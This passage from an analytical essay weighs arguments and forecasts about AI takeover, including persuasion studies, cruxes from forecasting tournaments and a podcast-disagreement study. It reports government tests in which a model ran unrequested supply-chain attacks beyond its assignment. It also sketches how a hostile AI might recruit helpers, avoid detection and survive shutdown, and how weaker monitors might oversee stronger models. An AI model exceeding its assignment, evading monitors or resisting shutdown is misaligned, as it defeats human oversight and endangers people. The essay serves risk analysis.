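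Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger human competition in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the idea that expert humans are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so the donation result does not refute their narrower prediction. Someone who donates after a good conversation might still refuse to betray an employer or break the law.

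A hostile AI could recruit helpers by persuading only a small fraction of the people it approached. If it approached 100 million people and one in 100,000 agreed to do something seriously wrong, it would have 1,000 helpers. But if one in 1,000 of the others reported the conversation, the authorities would receive about 100,000 reports. The AI could do better by choosing people carefully, or by paying them for work that looks innocent. A superintelligence should be very good at both. Better persuasion increases the number of helpers, but the risk of exposure depends on how many people the AI has to approach and what they learn from the approach.

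The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that models could finish a long simulated cyberattack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that AISI later tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, without the filters OpenAI uses against dangerous cyber activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

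These tests are strong evidence that AI can carry out a complicated attack without a person guiding each step. They also show that a model may go beyond its assignment when it runs without its developer's filters. They do not show that it could hide for months from people searching for it. Breaking into a computer once is also much easier than controlling enough of the world's computers to survive a coordinated shutdown.

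Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could monitor more capable systems by continuously reading their memories, outputs and emails. A useful test would be to give a capable model a harmless secret task and see how often a weaker monitor noticed. Success would be encouraging for systems near the present level, but would not guarantee that the same monitor could understand a superintelligence's plans. The monitor would also have to be trustworthy, which depends partly on whether AI systems would collude.

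Defenders can also prepare for attacks they fail to detect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to worries about cyberattacks and biological threats by calling for resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. Their argument that limits outside an AI will contain its power therefore depends partly on people following this recommendation, which forecasters should not assume will happen.

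The trials of laboratory help, persuasion and cyber skill provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could keep running without people. An AI could excel in all three and still depend on technicians to replace a broken cooling pump. To measure progress, observers could record how long a data center and its power station run before they need a person, and what share of their spare parts comes from factories without workers.

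AI Futures Project agrees that industry presents more obstacles than office work, especially if companies have to build robots and refit factories, but does not consider them insurmountable. Karnofsky expects people to remove many of these obstacles for profit, by putting AI in charge of large numbers of vehicles and robots. A hostile AI might therefore be able to wait while people built an independent economy for it, rather than having to build one in secret. If so, the spread of ordinary industrial robots would be better evidence about this condition than any test of a model's intelligence.

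### Whether a superintelligence must win by definition

People who expect humanity to lose can answer all these doubts by saying that a superintelligence would overcome the difficulty, and that an AI that could not would not be a superintelligence. This makes the ability to defeat humanity part of the definition of superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, which Kraus quotes, covers only mental tasks. An AI could meet it while its developer still controlled its computers and it had no robots, money or allies.

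Including power in the definition of "superintelligence" makes the conclusion certain, but it also makes the premise harder to accept. The invented figures from the beginning, which gave a 0.12 chance of takeover, can illustrate the effect on the forecast. Suppose that "superintelligence" means an AI that would certainly win, and that half of the very capable systems qualify, whatever their goals.

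| What "superintelligence" means | It arrives | Its goals are misaligned | It then takes over | P(takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far better than people at mental tasks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Certain to win a conflict with humanity | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| The first meaning for arrival, the second for takeover | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 |

The first two rows describe the same risk in different words. The last row doubles that risk by changing the definition halfway through. Anyone who uses the stronger definition therefore has to argue that such an AI will exist, and to address factories, allies and detection as well as progress in software.

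Some formal definitions of intelligence exclude resources from the start. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve high reward in a wide range of environments. In simplified form:

intelligence = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × reward the system can expect there)

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages a system's performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. In an online discussion, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, one participant says that a billion dollars would greatly increase his ability to achieve his goals without making him more intelligent. Another replies that the measure rightly excludes the money, because it belongs to the state of one particular world and a system brings only its reasoning to every environment. A conflict with humanity would also happen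 in one particular world, from one starting position. A system with an excellent average could still lose from a bad enough start, as the chess program Stockfish did without its queen.

*The Power of Intelligence* considers a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, computing power and memory that is still subject to the laws of physics. It questions the common assumption that such a system's power would be practically unbounded. Even unlimited thinking cannot supply a fact that no available evidence reveals. This limit might matter little in practice, because a superintelligence could defeat humanity long before it reached the limits of physics. Critics who appeal to physical limits therefore have to show that those limits would protect humanity, which is much harder than showing that they exist.

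In their newsletter guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined." AI Futures Project responds by citing a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), which uses similar arguments to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake could count as larger or smaller than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger. This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but it does not show that greater intelligence would be enough to defeat humanity.

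Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would certainly win, which shows how decisive advanced technology can be. But it arrives with its weapons already made, so the comparison omits the period in which the AI has to acquire its technology. A single engineer who went back to 1825 with perfect knowledge of modern weapons would first have to find money, materials and workers, and train people to make tools that did not yet exist. A superintelligence might do all this far faster, and it would start in a world with modern factories.

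The two sides also disagree about how much self-improvement would shorten that period. AI Futures Project expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself between 2027 and 2035 and to become so capable that calculations about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think better software could not remove obstacles outside the software, but they concede they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. If it does, forecasters could compare how quickly the software improves with how quickly AI systems gain working robots, factories and legal authority. If AI systems also gained these much faster than before, Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for expecting people to stay in control would be much weaker.

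## Where forecasters who disagree part ways

Sceptics and pessimists disagree about so many steps that it is hard to tell which disagreements most affect their forecasts. Researchers have tried to find out by bringing the two sides together and by comparing the reasons each side gives in public.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates for AI.

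| Who estimated | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they also thought catastrophe nearly six times as likely. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about whether anyone would survive one. If the superforecasters had expected one catastrophe in four to end in extinction, as the experts' medians imply, their estimate of extinction would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%. The comparison is rough, because dividing one median by another does not give any particular participant's probability.

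Neither side persuaded the other much. They often agreed about AI in the near future, although the superforecasters expected slower progress on some questions. For example, they predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated how fast AI was improving, the superforecasters by more, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

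Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not understood the case for concern. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

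### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025.

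The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on AI and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and they tried to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

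| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned participants and the sceptics moved slightly closer in their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, but mostly not because of each other's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

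The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so we can't judge from the size of the gap how divided experts are in general. The gap's persistence after so much discussion is more informative. Simple ignorance of the other side's case can't easily explain it, because in a survey at the end, each group summarized the other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other group had written for itself.

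However, the sceptics' summaries of the concerned group's arguments include nothing like Soares's argument for catastrophe, that humanity can survive only if many things go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project pointed out that this is the first argument listed for the concerned group. The sceptics' own list begins with the opposite claim, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. So the sceptics may have understood the concerned group's individual points about AI without seeing why it considered disaster the default.

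### How much the difficulty of killing everyone matters

Rosenberg and colleagues sort the sceptics' reasons into six kinds:

- Extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time.
- Killing everyone is hard, and many people could survive even a very deadly attack.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- There is not enough evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people.
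- People will probably solve the problems of aligning and controlling AI.
- The year 2100 is too soon, even if dangerous AI arrives eventually.

Only the second is directly about how extinction would happen. Under that heading, the report quotes two sceptics. It also quotes five concerned participants who named the difficulty of killing everyone as one of the sceptics' best arguments. These quotations suggest that concerned participants may consider this objection at least as central to scepticism as sceptics do, though the quotations are not a count of opinions. One concerned participant added that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. Such an intention is also one of RAND's four requirements.

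The time limit makes the objection stronger. A sceptic the report calls James said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. He expected it would take time to build a superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. An argument about how extinction would happen can therefore lower a forecast for 2100 much more than a forecast with no end date.

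Concerned and sceptical participants also disagree about how likely AI is to kill most of humanity, whether or not anyone survives. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant answered 32% and the median sceptic 1%. If sceptics doubted only that an AI could reach the last survivors, the two groups should have given similar answers. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the disagreement is "deeper than the question of whether a very small number of humans will survive".

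The last step, from mass death to existential catastrophe, still makes a difference. Dividing each group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by its estimate of mass death gives about 63% for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics. The table shows what each group's estimate of existential catastrophe would be if it kept its own estimate of mass death but used the other group's ratio.

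| Group | Mass death | Existential catastrophe, own ratio | Existential catastrophe, other group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 0.12% | 0.63% |
| Concerned | 32% | 20% | 3.8% |

A concerned participant who adopted the sceptics' view of survival would therefore cut their forecast by about four-fifths. A sceptic who adopted the concerned group's view would multiply their forecast by five, but it would still be far below 1 in 100. Neither change would bring the two groups' forecasts together. These ratios of medians are rough, and an existential catastrophe could also unfold too slowly to count as mass death within five years.

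### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant would consider catastrophe if the event did not happen.

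They were looking for questions that would change a forecast in expectation. An event that would alarm a sceptic makes a poor crux in this sense if the sceptic is almost certain it will not happen. To measure a question's value, suppose someone gives existential catastrophe a probability u. The crux has probability c of happening, and the person's estimate will become a if it does and b if it doesn't. The share of the person's uncertainty that the answer will remove, on average, is:

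share = 1 − [c × H(a) + (1 − c) × H(b)] / H(u)

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when an event is certain or impossible and greatest when it has a 50% chance. A question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%. If u is 20%, c is 35%, a is 28% and b is 15.7%, the share is about 2%, which was a good score by this project's standards.

The table gives the median estimates of existential catastrophe for six of the questions.

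| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.75% | 0.19% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.00% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
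| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Most people who study alignment carefully accept a solution in theory | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2% | 23.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 18.9% |

The question about lethal technology comes closest to testing whether the extinction mechanism matters to a forecast. The median sceptic would put the probability of existential catastrophe about four times as high if the answer were yes than if it were no, while the median concerned participant would not change the estimate. This fits the concerned participants' stated view that the method is irrelevant, since people who expect a superintelligence to find its own method have little reason to care what superforecasters think about future weapons.

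However, the result is weaker than it looks. Participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, which is about what superforecasters will believe rather than what weapons will exist. The sceptics may partly be reacting to the news that people they trust had become more worried. It is also slightly odd that both 0.75% and 0.19% are above the sceptics' overall median of 0.12%. This can happen when each median comes from a different person, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Even if the answer were yes, the median sceptic would remain more than 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant.

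Each group would learn most from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For sceptics those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the goals its makers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if people they trust changed their minds, participants would see it as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable, but it means that the best predictor of a participant's future forecast was a change in other people's views rather than a fact about AI.

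Several events that people often discuss as signs of danger would not change the median participant's forecast in either group. These included average American economic growth of at least 4% a year to 2030, a law requiring developers to test AI before release, and a combination of academic reviews and popular apps produced entirely by AI. Some participants pointed out that 4% growth would not be very surprising by historical standards and might have nothing to do with AI.

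### The question that would bring them closest together

The strongest crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. Some version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

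For example, a sceptic whom the report calls Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, while a participant it calls Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities, Blake will rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap will widen. If evaluators do not find them, Yael will fall to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Both participants think the second outcome is more likely. After weighting each outcome by how likely the pair think it is, the researchers expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5%.

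The best crux in the study would reduce disagreement mainly by reassuring concerned participants. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1% after a positive result, but gave that result only a 1% chance. Among concerned participants, a positive result would make some worry more, because dangerous AI had come sooner than expected, and others worry less, because evaluators had caught it in time.

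No crux did better partly because someone with a low forecast cannot consistently think a large increase is likely. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several surprising events together could still change that person's forecast a lot, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. With only 11 people in each group, they also could not reliably rank most of the questions.

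### How the wording changes the answer

"Existential catastrophe" had a much narrower meaning in this project than in Carlsmith's forecast. It meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity did not recover for at least a million years. A collapse counted only if the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for that whole period. Vermeer's example, with 800,000 survivors, would count only if their descendants never became much more numerous. If an AI took permanent control but kept billions of people alive in a rich economy, that would not count, though it would fit Carlsmith's description of disempowerment.

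The definition affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant lowered their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe after deciding that a takeover was more likely to take a form that the definition excluded. Anyone who saw only the lower number might think the participant had become less worried about losing control to AI.

The project also included two versions of some questions, one meant to take about ten minutes to answer and the other about an hour. One pair was about "escalating warning shots," in which AI systems kill increasing numbers of people in separate events.

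| Version | Sceptics, if it happens | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.32% | 37% | 23.3% |
| Longer | 1.30% | 17% | 23.4% |

In the quick version, the median concerned participant would become more worried if the warning shots happened. In the longer version, the concerned group's median forecast was lower with the warning shots than without them. The difference may come from the wording, the extra time or the small number of participants. Whatever the cause, a single figure for how a group would react to an event is not very reliable.

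Conditional questions are also ambiguous because a forecaster can consider only what an event would cause, or everything it would reveal about the world. Suppose she learns that the United States has passed a strict law on AI. She might think the law makes people safer, but also infer that something frightening must have happened to persuade Congress to pass it. She could then raise her estimate without thinking the law is harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in the second way. The fall from 25% to 6% if alignment researchers halve their estimates therefore does not measure how much alignment research would reduce the danger.

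### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Participants estimated the chance of at least one of three outcomes within a thousand years: AI causes extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or AI makes people's lives very bad, with average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

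The study cannot separate the effects of three changes to the question, so it does not show that the forecasters disagree mainly about timing. The new question covered a longer period, included outcomes that people could survive, and listed several outcomes separately, which can raise the total probability through the unpacking effect.

Other answers do support the idea that timing matters. Both groups expected that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require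 people.

The groups agreed closely about AI's capability but not about when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The Forecasting Research Institute says more research is needed on what sceptics expect to happen between AI reaching that capability and gaining that power.

It names four main sources of disagreement, which match the four factors in the product at the beginning fairly well.

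| What the groups disagree about | Closest factor in the forecast |
|---|---|
| How long it will take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant field | Very capable AI |
| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | Misaligned goals |
| How well society will respond to the danger | Takeover |
| Whether killing every human will remain difficult for an advanced AI | Extinction after takeover |

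The institute did not estimate how much each factor contributes to the gap. Moderate differences on all four could produce a very large gap between forecasts. For example, if one person's estimate for each factor is four times another's, their forecast will be 256 times as high.

A disagreement about what counts as evidence underlies these four. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. In the discussion below the institute's summary, one reader suggested that this difference might result from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed but thought this did not help the concerned group's case, since long arguments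 about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade forecasters with excellent records.

That is a fair point against great confidence, but those records come mostly from questions about the next two years or less. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know how much accuracy declines over many decades. Most of the project's questions will have answers by the end of 2030. Those answers will show which group understood the near future better, but it will still be unclear how far that group deserves more trust about 2100.

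### What podcast guests disagree about

The 22 participants knew that researchers were studying their disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, revised September 2026) instead examined what people had already said in public. It used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and their supporting premises. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral.

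The models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, even if the two speakers had never met, and looked for incompatible claims. They then picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else, and sorted them by type.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: one thing brings about or prevents another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
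| Forecast: something will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgment | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up a much larger share of the disagreements than of the premises. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns would match. The differences are too large to be chance variation in which conclusions the study included. The 95% interval for the excess is 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points for causal claims and 11.1 to 19.0 for forecasts.

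The 40.1% covers disagreement over causal claims of every kind, not just those about extinction mechanisms. A causal claim here is any claim that one thing produces, changes or prevents another. Two of Yann LeCun's causal premises, for example, are unrelated to how people would die. One is that a personal AI assistant will block attempts at manipulation, much as a filter blocks spam. The other is that gradual progress will let developers add safeguards as they go.

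The catalogue of arguments about existential risk better shows how often the method comes up. It contains 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic arguments. By a strict count, only three of the 70 concern a means of killing or the difficulty of killing everyone, and each comes from a single speaker. The two optimistic ones are that AI depends on human infrastructure and that language models give little real help with biological weapons. The pessimistic one is that companies are building robots that armies will use to kill. A looser count could add the claim that Earth lacks the materials and energy for a runaway AI.

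Two further arguments are objections that nobody has supplied a mechanism. One is that people who predict doom invent a mechanism when asked for one, which makes their belief resemble a religion. The most common pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers made, is that misaligned goals lead to the displacement of humanity, with no method specified. The most common optimistic argument, which ten speakers made, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. If guests on this podcast are typical, public debate is mostly about whether a dangerous AI will exist and whether people can control it.

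However, the way the study finds disagreements may make the method of extinction seem less important than it is. The models record a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims, and a pessimist who considers the method irrelevant will usually say nothing about it. For example, LeCun's argument includes three premises about biological and chemical weapons, one of which is that building such a weapon takes practical expertise a language model cannot provide. The study compares his argument with Roman Yampolskiy's, which is about whether anyone can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence and includes nothing about weapons. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them root disagreements, and none concerned LeCun's points about weapons.

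The dispute over whether a forecast needs a pathway may also be hard to find in the table, because it concerns standards of evidence. When a model labeled a disagreement about such standards as something outside the five types, *Why They Disagree* reclassified it as a value judgment. For example, the dispute between the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom over whether it is valid to assign a probability to AI catastrophe at all is counted as a value judgment rather than as "causal".

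The study covers one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and people may have reasons they do not give in an interview. Using language models to analyze the interviews adds some uncertainty too. Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models extracted for 30 speakers and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, which is good evidence that the models rarely invented what guests said. But the students did not check whether the models had correctly identified the disagreements and sorted them into types, and the percentages in the table depend on both.
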